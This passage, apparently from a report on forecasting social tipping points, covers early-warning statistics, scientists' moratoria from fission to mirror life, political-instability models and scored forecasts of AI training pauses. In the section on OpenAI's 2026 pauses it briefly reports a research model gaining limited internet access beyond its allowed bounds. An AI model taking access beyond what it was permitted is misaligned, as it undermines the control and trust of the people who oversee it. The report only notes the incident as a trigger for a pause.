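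Rare events make the false alarms more important. Suppose a group of movements each have a 5 percent chance of tipping in a given year, and a signal catches 80 percent of those that will tip but also goes off for 20 percent of those that won't. These rates are better than most in the table. Out of 1,000 movements, 50 will tip and 40 of them will set off the alarm. Of the 950 that won't tip, 190 will set it off too. The chance that a movement with an alarm will tip is therefore

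40 / (40 + 190) = 17 percent

The alarm more than triples the probability of tipping, which could justify closer attention or some modest preparation. But anyone who announces after each alarm that a movement is about to tip will be wrong about five times out of six. Only 10 of the 770 movements without an alarm tip, or 1.3 percent, so the absence of an alarm is also informative.

A second alarm with the same error rates would raise the probability to 46 percent if its errors were independent of the first one's. Variance and correlation don't have independent errors, because researchers calculate both from the same record and one unusual period can raise both. A survey of how many people privately want change would be a better second source.

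### Newer methods

Some researchers now try to estimate the date of a transition. If the distance to the tipping point shrinks steadily, the equation given earlier implies that λ² falls linearly, so a forecaster can extend the line to zero. If the shocks also stay the same size, the forecaster can use variance alone, because 1/variance² falls linearly too. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) estimates a tipping date for a major ocean current from changes in its variance and correlation. That is a test on climate data, and a social trend is much less likely to stay linear.

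The margin of error is also large. If λ falls from 1 to 0.71 per day over five years, the line reaches zero in another five years. With 1,000 daily readings at each end, the 95 percent range for the remaining time runs from about two years to 20. With 100 readings at each end, there are too few to show that λ has fallen.

Long records are easier to get from simulations. In *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014) found up to 250 years of warning before the circulation collapsed in a climate model, but only after about 550 years of monitoring.

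Other methods use data from many places or people at once, which could partly make up for a short record. Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe simulations of vaccination in which clusters of opponents become more numerous as an outbreak approaches, then merge into larger groups. A related technique identifies a group of variables that start to fluctuate strongly together while becoming less connected to all the others. Liu and colleagues applied it to real data from before the bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in 2008 and reported that it worked, though again in hindsight.

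Neural networks may help separate gradual transitions from abrupt ones. Bury and colleagues (2021) trained one on many simulated systems, some approaching tipping points, and it learned to distinguish several types of transition. Farahbakhsh and colleagues say such networks usually outperform variance and correlation on real records of abrupt change, but the only social test they describe used simulated opinions about vaccines. A network trained on simulations would probably also do badly if real movements behaved differently from the simulated ones.

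Farahbakhsh and colleagues are hopeful about social data because, in several models that link people to an environment, warning signals appeared in human behaviour when the environmental data showed no reliable ones. But they accept that surveys are usually too infrequent to use and that social-media users may not represent the population.

### Looking at people instead of fluctuations

Bentley and colleagues doubt that a society resembles a ball in a well, and think that warning of its transitions requires entirely different indicators. They recommend measuring people's thresholds, their ties to one another and how much they differ. Their example is a banking system, in which loans between banks are the ties and each bank's cash reserves determine how large a loss it can survive. A regulator with this information could see that one bank's failure would bring down several others, even if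 the markets had been calm for years.

This approach fits the evidence from theory and experiments better than time series do, since neither Watts's cascade condition nor Andreoni's predictions were based on fluctuations. It also works for the walkout, where turnout did not show that some employees were waiting for others, but a confidential survey could.

The drawback of these indicators is that people don't report their thresholds the way banks report their reserves. The indicators can reasonably be expected to work better than variance and correlation, but this hasn't been shown, because nobody has yet measured how often they raise false alarms in real societies. They also don't give a date for the transition.

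A cruder version needs less data. *A method to identify positive tipping points to accelerate low-carbon transitions*, published in 2025, sets out how to assess whether a similar system has tipped elsewhere and whether the forces that reinforce change could overwhelm those that resist it. For electric cars in the UK, the evidence for a tipping point includes Norway's rapid switch, falling costs and a growing charging network, and the evidence against includes misinformation and lobbying by established firms. A forecaster could make the same assessment of a political coalition in an afternoon, but the result would depend heavily on which earlier coalitions they judged similar.

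## Historical cases: moratoria and restraint among scientists

Scientists have made well-known attempts to hold back in research on nuclear fission, recombinant DNA, bird flu, heritable genome editing and mirror life. These attempts are the natural precedents for a coalition of researchers who might agree to do the same. Some worked within weeks and others failed.

Successful moratoria are rare. In *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu*, Grady (2012) counted only one suspension of biomedical research in the United States before flu researchers paused their work in 2012, and it began in 1974. A forecaster at the start of 2011 would therefore have had a base rate of one in 37 years, or about 3 percent a year, for all of American biomedicine, and a far lower rate for any single field.

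### Fission: refusal in 1939, agreement in 1940

The physicist Leo Szilard worried about nuclear weapons before anyone discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in a few countries share dangerous results only with one another. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reconstructs what followed, using letters, cables and interviews. Leading British physicists thought Szilard's chain reaction unworkable and secrecy alien to science. Szilard predicted that action would seem premature to many people until it was too late. His prediction gave no date or probability, but it is the closest thing to a recorded forecast in any of the five fields.

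Chemists and physicists discovered fission in December 1938, so hardly anyone could have considered the question six months before the 1939 appeal. Events then moved quickly:

- 2 February 1939: Szilard writes to Frédéric Joliot in Paris about possible secrecy and says a cable may follow. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, writes to Joliot about fission without mentioning secrecy.
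- 16 March: Joliot's group reports in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons, which a chain reaction needs. The Columbia physicists send off similar papers the same day.
- About 19 March: Fermi reluctantly agrees with Szilard and Edward Teller to delay the Columbia papers.
- 31 March: Victor Weisskopf, another refugee physicist, cables Paris. He suggests that authors send papers to journals as usual, to establish who was first, but that printing wait.
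- About 5 April: the French reply that the idea is reasonable but too late. Joliot soon follows with "my opinion is to publish now".
- 22 April: *Nature* prints the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, which helps set off official research in Britain and Germany.

By early April, prominent physicists in Britain, a rival group in Washington and Niels Bohr had agreed to cooperate. Only the Paris and Columbia groups were doing the key experiments, so Joliot's refusal was enough to end the attempt. His group feared losing credit and funding to competitors. They also doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. An erroneous press release had made it seem that the main result was already public in America. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official account, attributes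 the failure to a letter in the *Physical Review* instead.

The Americans' thresholds were close to unanimity. They were willing to wait only if nearly everyone else did, because they knew they would lose out if others published. After the French refused, Columbia released its papers. One holdout could stop this agreement, just as changing one person's threshold stopped the riot in Granovetter's crowd. The French also expected the pact to fail, which contributed to its failure.

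After war began in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. Szilard held back one of his papers in February 1940 and persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back his thesis in April. He also wanted Columbia to hide its measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Fermi objected, but George Pegram, the senior physicist overseeing the group, eventually asked him to keep the measurement secret. German scientists later wrongly ruled out carbon for their reactors, and Weart thinks that publishing the measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war. When Szilard asked a government committee for help, an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

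Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, then used his seat on the National Research Council to propose that journals send him sensitive papers before publication. Authors would eventually get credit, with the original date of submission. The editors agreed, and within a few weeks the censorship of American fission research was complete. Weart puts Breit's move around the beginning of June, while the Smyth Report dates his proposal to a meeting in April. Whether a forecast of the date was right could depend on which account was used. The Smyth Report describes the arrangement as voluntary and still nominally in force in June 1945.

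Ernest Lawrence, who ran the leading nuclear laboratory at Berkeley, wrote to Breit that he would have opposed such a plan six months earlier, but now felt that the country was essentially on a war footing. This is unusually good evidence of a change of mind because Lawrence described it at the time. If a forecaster had asked him in December 1939 whether he supported such a plan, he would have said no. To predict the change, the forecaster would have needed to ask what he would do if Germany overran France.

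Breit's plan was also easier to join. The 1939 plan required competitors in several countries to trust one another, while Breit's required the cooperation of a handful of American editors. One of them, John Tate of the *Physical Review*, handled nearly every important American physics paper.

### Recombinant DNA: a warning in public

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers have joined from different organisms. In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg postponed an experiment that would have put genes from a tumour virus into a common gut bacterium, after colleagues objected. Their concerns led to a first conference at Asilomar, California, in January 1973. That June, researchers at a Gordon Conference, a small scientific meeting, heard how easy joining DNA had become. They voted to send a letter asking the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards and, by a much narrower margin, to make the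 letter public. *Science* printed it in September.

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that in April 1974 Berg brought together seven scientists from the first Asilomar meeting, and that on 26 July *Science* published a letter asking researchers everywhere to stop certain experiments until an international conference had assessed the risks. Many scientists protested, but everyone complied. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in February 1975 and replaced the moratorium with safety rules that became stricter as the risk rose. The conference's statement was published that June as *Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975). Grady dates the end of the moratorium to 1976, the year of the first federal guidelines.

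This case best supports the view that such events can be foreseen. Ten months before the moratorium, readers of *Science* could have known that people in the field were alarmed and had asked the Academy to act. But the Gordon letter requested a study, and no field had ever called a moratorium of this kind. A sensible forecaster might have thought recommendations likely and a halt possible but unlikely. The people at the April meeting knew much more, three months before the public did.

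Restraint delayed some of the researchers' experiments by months. The signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the method and were giving up some of their own lead. That probably made the request more credible than one from scientists with nothing to lose.

### Bird flu: a 60-day pause that lasted a year

In 2011 two laboratories altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. On 20 December the US government asked *Nature* and *Science* to withhold the details, as reported in Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012). On 20 January 2012, the heads of both laboratories and other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on work that could make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's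 *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012). Their letter announcing the pause, *Pause on avian flu transmission research*, by Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues (2012), had 39 signatories.

Ron Fouchier, who led one of the laboratories, said that he, Adolfo García-Sastre and Yoshihiro Kawaoka had started the letter. In CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*, he admitted that they were concerned the government might stop the research. A short voluntary pause would disrupt their work less than a government-imposed stop, particularly as both studies were finished.

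A member of the public could have known nothing specific a year earlier. Fouchier described his results at a conference in September 2011, which gave attentive outsiders four months' notice of a possible outcry. The laboratories and their funder, the US National Institutes of Health, could have foreseen it sooner. But even someone who foresaw the outcry would have had to guess whether it would lead to a pause, a government ban or nothing.

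The announced length of the pause was a poor forecast too. In October 2012, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka wrote in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* (2012) that some countries had met the conditions for resuming and others were close. The researchers did not lift the pause until January 2013 (WGBH, *Scientists Put an End to Moratorium on Bird Flu Research*, 2013), after 369 days, about six times as long as planned. The dispute continued, and in October 2014 the US government paused funding for some of the same kind of work.

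### Heritable genome editing: a norm without a moratorium

Heritable genome editing makes changes to the DNA of embryos, eggs or sperm that later generations can inherit. It became a practical concern after 2012 because a new tool, CRISPR, made editing cheap and easy. In March 2015 scientists published two calls for restraint, and in April a Chinese team reported editing human embryos that could not have developed into babies.

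The organisers of an international summit in Washington that December declared it would be irresponsible to use the technique to make babies until it was safe and had broad public support. This was a committee's statement that no clinic or laboratory had signed, and nobody had the power to stop one that went ahead.

In November 2018, just before a second summit in Hong Kong, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. Few outsiders expected the announcement, but in April He had told the American Nobel laureate Craig Mello about a pregnancy. Mello replied that he disapproved, but he did not make the pregnancy public. A Chinese court later sent He to prison.

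The scandal did not lead to a global moratorium, although 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries called for one in *Nature* in March 2019. They proposed that it last perhaps five years, with each country free to decide what to do afterwards. Two pioneers of CRISPR, Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, signed, as did Berg, but Jennifer Doudna, who shared the 2020 Nobel Prize with Charpentier, did not. The national academies went on developing standards for possible future use.

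That outcome was easier to foresee than He's experiment. The organisers of the Hong Kong summit had condemned He but also said it was time to define a responsible path towards clinical trials. Anyone who read their statement in November could have seen that influential people disagreed with a moratorium and that the 2019 call would struggle. Many countries already prohibited the practice by law, which may have made a further agreement seem less necessary. Because of those laws, the call's failure is also not evidence that most scientists were willing to edit babies.

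### Mirror life: agreement before there is anything to stop

Many of life's molecules could exist in left- and right-handed forms, but living things generally use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. It might escape immune systems and predators that evolved to recognise ordinary bacteria, and so spread through people, crops and wild ecosystems.

A 1992 letter in *Science* and a 2010 article in *WIRED*, both quoted in *Opening remarks* (Smith, 2025), raised the danger of mirror life. Even so, some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists chose mirror bacteria as a leading candidate at a February 2019 meeting to find exciting projects for the US National Science Foundation, according to *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*, in The Scientist, reports that enthusiasm faded as synthetic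 biologists talked to scientists in other fields.

In December 2024, 38 researchers from ten countries warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria without strong evidence that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Several of the researchers had once hoped to create such bacteria, according to the J. Craig Venter Institute. Here, argument changed what people wanted, whereas in most of the earlier models and experiments people waited for others to move first.

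A forecaster in early 2024 would have had little public evidence to use, since the group was still working on its analysis. The old warnings would not have helped much, because decades of inaction and a wave of enthusiasm had followed them.

The argument since then has mostly been about where to stop on the way to a mirror bacterium. One possible stopping point is the mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the structure that builds proteins in a cell. At a September 2025 workshop, one speaker thought the ribosome might be a red line, while another thought it was too early to identify ways of reducing the risk, according to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed a code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders. By February 2026, some scientists regarded the ribosome as a line nobody should cross, while others wanted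 to use it to manufacture drugs, according to WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026).

A global moratorium on mirror life was still a proposal in July 2026, when BBC Science Focus' *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* described one as a sensible first step. The biochemist David Perrin told the magazine that the evidence of danger is weak, partly because some mirror molecules do provoke immune responses in animals. Nobody was known to be trying to build a mirror organism.

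That same month, the US government issued its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which bars federal funding for a broad class of dangerous research. A footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms to that class. The policy does not yet cover privately funded work (CIDRAP, *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

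By late 2025 an observer could have predicted that a policy of this kind was coming, because President Trump had ordered one in May. His order set a 120-day deadline, which ran out in early September 2025. The policy is dated 20 July 2026, so a forecast based on the deadline would have been more than ten months early.

Scientists have given up little so far by not pursuing mirror life. According to *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), it may be ten to 30 years away, and researchers can still work on useful mirror molecules. The case shows that scientists can agree on a danger early, but their agreement has not yet had to stop anyone who badly wanted to go ahead, which is a reason for caution about proposals to copy it in AI.

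### What separated the fast agreements from the failures

| Attempt | Who had to agree | Cost of restraint | What set it off | Speed | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | A few rival laboratories; some members were friends | Credit and perhaps funding | Neutron experiments and fear of Hitler | Refused in about a week | No |
| Fission, 1940 | A few US editors and a small field of authors, many acquainted | Delayed credit | German victories in Europe | Weeks | Yes |
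| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | A small field whose leaders knew one another | Months of delay on some experiments | An easy new technique | Three months from Berg's meeting | Yes, until rules replaced it |
| Bird flu, 2012 | A small field; 39 people signed | 60 days planned, 369 in the end | A government request to withhold results | One month | Yes, apparently |
| Genome editing, 2015 and 2019 | Any capable clinic in any country, mostly strangers | Little for most, possible fame for a few | Edited embryos, then edited babies | No moratorium | He broke the 2015 norm |
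| Mirror life, from 2024 | 38 authors at first, then several whole fields | Very little so far | A working group's analysis | US funding ban after 19 months, no global moratorium | Not yet tested |

The people who agreed in 1940, 1974 and 2012 controlled nearly all of the relevant work or the journals that published it, while in 1939 and 2018 someone outside the agreement could continue the work alone. This makes a moratorium harder to tip than the naming game in Centola's experiment, where a committed quarter of the group won over most of the rest. A new social norm would be a success with 90 percent participation, but a moratorium could be useless if the remaining 10 percent includes the leading laboratory.

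In the successful agreements, scientists also made only limited commitments. The physicists would eventually get credit, the biologists promised to stop only until a conference, and the flu researchers promised to stop for only 60 days. But a limit was not sufficient, because the 2019 call had one too. Personal ties weren't sufficient either, since Weisskopf was a close friend of Hans Halban, one of Joliot's two main collaborators, and their friendship did not change the answer from Paris.

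An outside threat helped in 1940 and 2012, but the recombinant DNA moratorium succeeded without one. Once the leading people had decided to act, each of the three successes took between a few weeks and about three months. An outsider who waits for clear signs of agreement will therefore have a short lead time.

These patterns come from only six cases, three successes and three failures, counting the 2015 statement and the 2019 call separately and leaving out mirror life. An irrelevant feature with a one-half chance of being present in each case has a 1 in 32 chance of separating the successes from the failures perfectly. Someone who checks 30 such features should therefore expect to find about one that does. For example, all three successes came in even-numbered years and all three failures in odd-numbered years.

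The two attempts to restrict publication of fission research are the best comparison because the danger, the field and many of the people were the same. But between April 1939 and June 1940, war began and spread, the plan improved and the French laboratory stopped being a competitor, so we can't tell even from this pair which change mattered most.

### Judging foreseeability after the fact

No probability forecasts of these agreements made beforehand seem to survive, so any judgement of how foreseeable they were has to come from the documents. Hindsight bias makes this difficult. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about events such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas. Those who were told how an event ended rated that ending as more likely, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know. They also tended to see the facts that pointed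 towards it as more relevant, and were largely unaware that knowing the ending had influenced them.

Hindsight is especially likely to distort memoirs and interviews. Decades later, Weisskopf recalled that he and his friends had known in 1939 that their attempt to keep fission results secret was hopeless. But the letters and cables show Blackett, Cockcroft, Bohr and the Washington group all agreeing to help, and Weart thinks the scheme came "within an inch of success". A forecaster reading that correspondence on 1 April 1939 could reasonably have given the scheme a fair chance.

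Documents written at the time can mislead too, because historians preserve and quote the ones that turned out to matter. Szilard warned physicists in 1935 and again in February 1939, the Gordon Conference letter appeared in 1973, and the two early warnings about mirror life came in 1992 and 2010. Only the Gordon letter led to a general agreement within a year, so a forecaster who predicted a moratorium after each of the five warnings would have been right once. The true success rate is probably lower, since people remember these warnings largely because of what happened later, and nobody has counted the warnings about other technologies that led to nothing.

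## Scored forecasts: uprisings, protests and pauses in AI training

Political scientists have estimated the probability of civil wars and uprisings in advance, and forecasters on public websites have done the same for pauses in AI training. These forecasts specify an event and a deadline, so they can be scored. Nobody seems to have estimated the probability of the scientists' moratoria beforehand.

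### Which countries are at risk

The best-known model of political instability comes from Goldstone, Bates and colleagues (2010), in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, whose work the CIA funded. It covers countries with more than 500,000 people from 1955 to 2003 and forecasts two years ahead. Instability here means a civil war, a genocide or mass killing of political opponents, or a sudden collapse of democracy or central authority. The model uses only four facts about a country:

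- its type of regime, in five categories from full autocracy to full democracy
- its infant mortality compared with the world average
- whether at least four neighbouring countries have major armed conflicts
- whether the state discriminates heavily against at least one minority

Regime type mattered most. The riskiest type was a partial democracy with factionalism, where leaders win office in competitive elections but rival blocs treat politics as winner-takes-all. The odds of instability there were about 37 times those in an otherwise similar full autocracy. Infant mortality at the 75th percentile, compared with the 25th, multiplied the odds by nearly seven.

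The political scientist James Vreeland objected that the coding of factionalism already includes low-level violence, such as voter intimidation, so the model might be using existing violence to predict more of it. Goldstone and colleagues added separate measures of unrest, and the effect of regime type did not change significantly, which answers most of the objection. Hindsight could still bias the coding, because someone who knows that a country later collapsed may be more likely to call its earlier politics factional.

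The bigger limitation for social tipping points is that the model's definition of instability excludes peaceful transitions to democracy, including several that ended communist rule in Eastern Europe. A good record on this model's events is therefore only indirect evidence that revolutions like those of 1989 can be forecast.

### What 80 percent accuracy means

Instability began in 1.9 percent of country-years, or 141 times in about 7,500, so a model that always predicted stability would be right 98 percent of the time. To avoid this problem, Goldstone and colleagues used a method from medicine. For each of 117 onsets, they randomly drew three comparison cases from countries in the same region that stayed stable. If an African country became unstable in 1969, they compared its conditions in 1967 with those in three African countries that were stable from at least 1965 to 1971.

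They then ranked all the cases by risk and set the cut-off so that the two kinds of error were about equally common. The model correctly classified 80.3 percent of the onsets and 81.8 percent of the stable cases. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) says models this accurate could bring major advances over the judgement of country experts.

But a quarter of the sample became unstable, against about one in 50 country-years in the world. Suppose the same error rates apply to 1,000 ordinary country-years. Instability will begin in 19 of them, and the model will flag 15. It will also flag about 179 of the 981 stable ones. The chance that a flagged country becomes unstable in the forecast year is therefore

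15 / (15 + 179) = 8 percent

This is about four times the base rate, while the risk for an unflagged country is about 0.5 percent. Error rates outside the sample could well be worse, because the comparison countries had to be stable for years before and after, which excluded many borderline cases.

In the sample, 87 percent of the country-years that the model placed in the top tenth by estimated risk preceded an onset. That is not the risk that a newly flagged country faces, because onsets were far more common in the sample than they are in the world.

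### Why a ranking is easier than a date

Goldstone and colleagues also estimated how many countries have an onset after first entering the top tenth. Almost half do within five years, and nearly 70 percent do within ten. In Africa and East Asia, almost 70 percent do within five.

If the risk of an onset is 50 percent over five years and stays constant, it is about 13 percent a year, or 1.1 percent a month. At that rate, 75 percent of countries would have an onset within ten years, which is fairly close to the estimate. So the risk seems to be spread thinly over the decade, with no sign of a peak.

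If 12 countries are in the top tenth, each with this risk, and their outcomes are independent, the chance that instability will begin in at least one of them within a year is about 81 percent. The chance that it will begin in a particular one of them next month is 1.1 percent. A forecaster could therefore be right about the group in most years and still almost always be wrong when naming a country and a month.

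This is hard to improve because the model's inputs, such as infant mortality and regime type, are usually much the same the month before an uprising as they were the previous spring. They can distinguish fragile countries from stable ones, which is a susceptibility forecast. To predict the month, a forecaster would need to track conditions that change from week to week, such as a disputed election, a rise in bread prices or a split in the army. Most of these pass without an uprising, much as most shocks die out in Watts's dense networks.

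A ranking is also easier to get right, because it only has to give the countries that tip a higher rank than most of the others. It can do that even if every stated probability is ten times too high.

### A record that got worse

A harder test is to try a model on events its makers had not yet seen. Goldstone and colleagues imagined an analyst in 1994 who used data up to that year to rank all countries for 1995, then added a year of data and repeated the ranking for each year up to 2004. The rankings covered 1,246 country-years, and the team's updated records list 21 onsets in that decade.

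The test was stricter than the original comparison because the imaginary analyst estimated the model's coefficients from earlier data only. It was still not fully realistic, because the four variables came from a search over data up to 2003, which nobody had in 1994. This is a milder version of the leakage that Peng and colleagues found in models of social-media cascades.

Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, reassessed the model over a longer period. Its predictive power varied a great deal over time, peaked in the same decade that Goldstone and colleagues had used for their test, and was relatively poor in more recent years. The Arab uprisings that began in late 2010 did not fully explain the decline, although the model was likely to miss them because they broke out in autocracies and it treats full autocracies as among the safest regimes. Bowlsby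 and colleagues conclude that the causes of instability change over time.

Some of the peak could also be luck. A model that correctly predicts 80 percent of onsets in the long run could easily predict anywhere from 13 to 20 out of 21. That would make a good decade followed by a mediocre one less surprising, though it wouldn't explain similar declines in other models.

Bowlsby and colleagues found similar declines in a model of armed conflict by Håvard Hegre and others, and in one of nonviolent uprisings by Erica Chenoweth and Jay Ulfelder. The uprisings model is the closest to the subject of social tipping. In *Can structural conditions explain the onset of nonviolent uprisings?* (2017), Chenoweth and Ulfelder tested whether conditions such as grievances, economic development and political opportunity could predict where major nonviolent campaigns would begin, and had only modest success.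 Ulfelder also helped to build the 2010 model, and Chenoweth is one of the people who reported its decline.

Newer projects forecast conflict month by month. ViEWS, run by researchers in Sweden and Norway, does so up to three years ahead. Recent fighting is a very strong predictor of conflict, so it is much easier to forecast that a war will continue than that one will begin in a peaceful country. Forecasting a tipping point is more like the second, harder task.

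### Protests, by the day

Protests are far more common than civil wars, so they can be forecast and scored by date and city. *‘Beating the news’ with EMBERS* (2014), by Naren Ramakrishnan and colleagues, describes a system that issued automatic warnings of civil unrest in ten Latin American countries from November 2012, using news, tweets, blogs and economic data. Each warning gave the date, place and type of protest, and the group likely to take part. An outside team compared the warnings with protests reported in newspapers.

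The average lead time was more than a week, but this overstates how early the warnings came. Lead time was measured to the date a newspaper reported the protest, which could be a day or more after it happened. A warning could also count as a match if its predicted date was several days off. Even so, about a fifth or more of the protests on the evaluators' list had no matching warning.

EMBERS did this in real time and could not adjust its forecasts afterwards, which makes its record more convincing than most. But one of its methods was to look for announcements of planned protests, which already have dates, just as Andreoni's poll gave each laboratory society a date on which to act. Most of these protests were also ordinary ones. Knowing that teachers will march on Tuesday is useful to the police, but it doesn't help much in predicting whether the rest of the city will join them.

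### Forecasts of an AI pause before 2026

The record on AI pauses is much shorter. Most of it comes from Metaculus, a site that combines probabilities given by volunteers.

*Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models* (jleibowich and will_aldred, 2023) asked whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would pause a model before 2025 because it had detected dangerous capabilities. The answer was no for all three. Anyone who gave each company a 5 percent chance earned a Brier score of 0.0025, and a 20 percent chance earned 0.04. A forecast of zero earned the best possible score, whether or not the forecaster had a reason for it. The three answers provide less evidence than three independent tests would, because the companies were working in the same conditions over the same 15 months.

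A second question, Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all* (2024), was whether at least one of the three companies would announce before 2026 that it was pausing all training runs above a certain size, and give safety as the reason. According to Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, a play-money copy of the question, a pause of any length would count.

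The Metaculus forecast was 5 percent with 82 forecasters and 2.5 percent with 85. By October 2025 it had fallen to 0.1 percent. Some of that fall was due to the shorter time remaining, since a steady risk of 2.5 percent a year comes to about 0.6 percent over 12 weeks. The rest suggests that forecasters had become more confident that the event would not happen.

Manifold users gave the same event 12 percent, apparently in late 2024, and a Metaculus forecast was 2.5 percent. If the answer was no, the squared errors were 0.014 for Manifold and 0.0006 for Metaculus. That difference is very weak evidence that the Metaculus forecast was better. A "no" had a probability of 97.5 percent on Metaculus and 88 percent on Manifold, so it favours Metaculus by a factor of only 1.1. It would take about 22 independent questions like this, all ending in "no", to favour Metaculus by a factor of ten.

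### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

The first pause came less than eight months after that deadline. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI had stopped some of its training for two weeks and that its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold. Smaller runs, other research and product work continued. The pause followed a July security incident involving OpenAI's models and was the first time the company had paused any part of its AI development over safety.

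OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. The company describes this second pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

The August pause was partly foreseeable. OpenAI had also concluded that an unreleased model, Astra, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, a policy that committed the company to pausing development at that level. A forecaster could have used the policy to split the question in two. If a model had a 30 percent chance of reaching that level within the year, and OpenAI had an 80 percent chance of then pausing, the chance of a pause by this route alone was 24 percent. Both numbers are guesses, but about something more definite than the mood of the industry. Asking what someone would do if a certain thing happened might also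 have revealed Ernest Lawrence's change of mind in 1940.

### Two market contracts

Kalshi and Polymarket are exchanges where people trade contracts on future events. A contract pays a dollar if the event happens, so a price of 10 cents implies a probability of about 10 percent.

Kalshi's contract terms, *AIPAUSE*, cover xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. The contract pays out if any of them pauses development or training on any model, or any other AI research, for safety reasons before the deadline. These terms are far broader than those of the Metaculus question. Longterm Wiki's *Kalshi AI Research Pause Market* preserves Kalshi's page from February 2026, on which a trader complained that companies routinely pause development and delay models over safety, which would mean that the event was already happening regularly.

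Records of the contract's price are patchy. ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027* (2026), which takes its prices from Kalshi's data feed, listed the contract at 10.0 percent on 3 June, before OpenAI's first pause. Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*, an undated listing of the same contract, shows 13 percent. ClearMarket also gave total trading to date as about $5,000, but Kalshi's page had shown $27,258 in February. A running total can't shrink, so one of the figures must be wrong or measure something else.

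The exact price matters little, because ClearMarket recorded only $4 of trades in 24 hours. The rules also bar employees of the four companies, and anyone else with inside information, from trading, so the people most likely to know about a coming pause could not legally move the price.

On 10 October, Polymarket posted that Anthropic had a 40 percent chance of pausing AI training by the end of the month, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) reported. The article said this scenario had been "considered fringe just months ago".

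The two prices cover very different lengths of time. Spread evenly, June's 10 percent over the remaining 212 days is about 0.35 percent a week, while October's 40 percent over three weeks is about 16 percent a week. The implied weekly risk was about 45 times as high in October, even though that contract required a pause by one particular company and the June contract required a pause by any of four. The ratio is rough because the contracts may define a pause differently, but no plausible difference in wording would explain most of the increase. Traders had presumably taken OpenAI's two pauses into account.

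### What the scores can show

OpenAI's August announcement appears to fit the wording of the Kalshi contract, but it may not settle the contract as a "yes", because exchanges apply a contract's detailed terms. *Mantic Monday*, a column about prediction markets, gives the example of a contract on whether Iran's Supreme Leader would leave power. Its terms also covered his being "prevented from fulfilling his duties", which might in theory include getting stuck in a lift. The outcome of Kalshi's contract would depend on whether a partial pause counts and whether *The New York Times*, which the exchange uses for verification, had reported it as a pause for safety reasons.

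Neither Kalshi's terms nor the report of Polymarket's price gives a settlement, so the table shows the Brier score for each possible outcome.

| Forecast | Event | Probability | Score if yes | Score if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, earlier | One of three companies pauses all large runs before 2026 | 2.5% | 0.95 | 0.0006 |
| Metaculus, autumn 2025 | Same | 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.000001 |
| Manifold | Same | 12% | 0.77 | 0.014 |
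| Kalshi, on ClearMarket | One of four companies pauses any AI research before 2027 | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Kalshi, on Solflare | Same | 13% | 0.76 | 0.017 |
| Polymarket | Anthropic pauses training by 31 October 2026 | 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |

A score of 0.81 is terrible for a single question, but even a well-calibrated forecaster would get it on one in ten of their 10 percent forecasts. A "yes" would still favour a 40 percent forecast over a 10 percent forecast by a factor of four, while a "no" would favour the 10 percent forecast by a factor of only 1.5.

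It takes roughly 40 to 60 independent questions to tell whether events forecast at 10 percent happen 10 percent of the time or 20. There have been only a handful of questions about AI pauses, and they concern the same few companies. The Polymarket price was also public, so investors and Anthropic's staff could see it before the company decided anything, and a high price might have encouraged either a pause or a firm denial.

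### One company's pause is not a coalition

For all of these pause questions, a single company stopping for a week for its own reasons counts as a pause. OpenAI did roughly that twice. In Granovetter's terms, it acted with a threshold of zero, meaning that it didn't need others to act first, but a cascade also requires others to follow.

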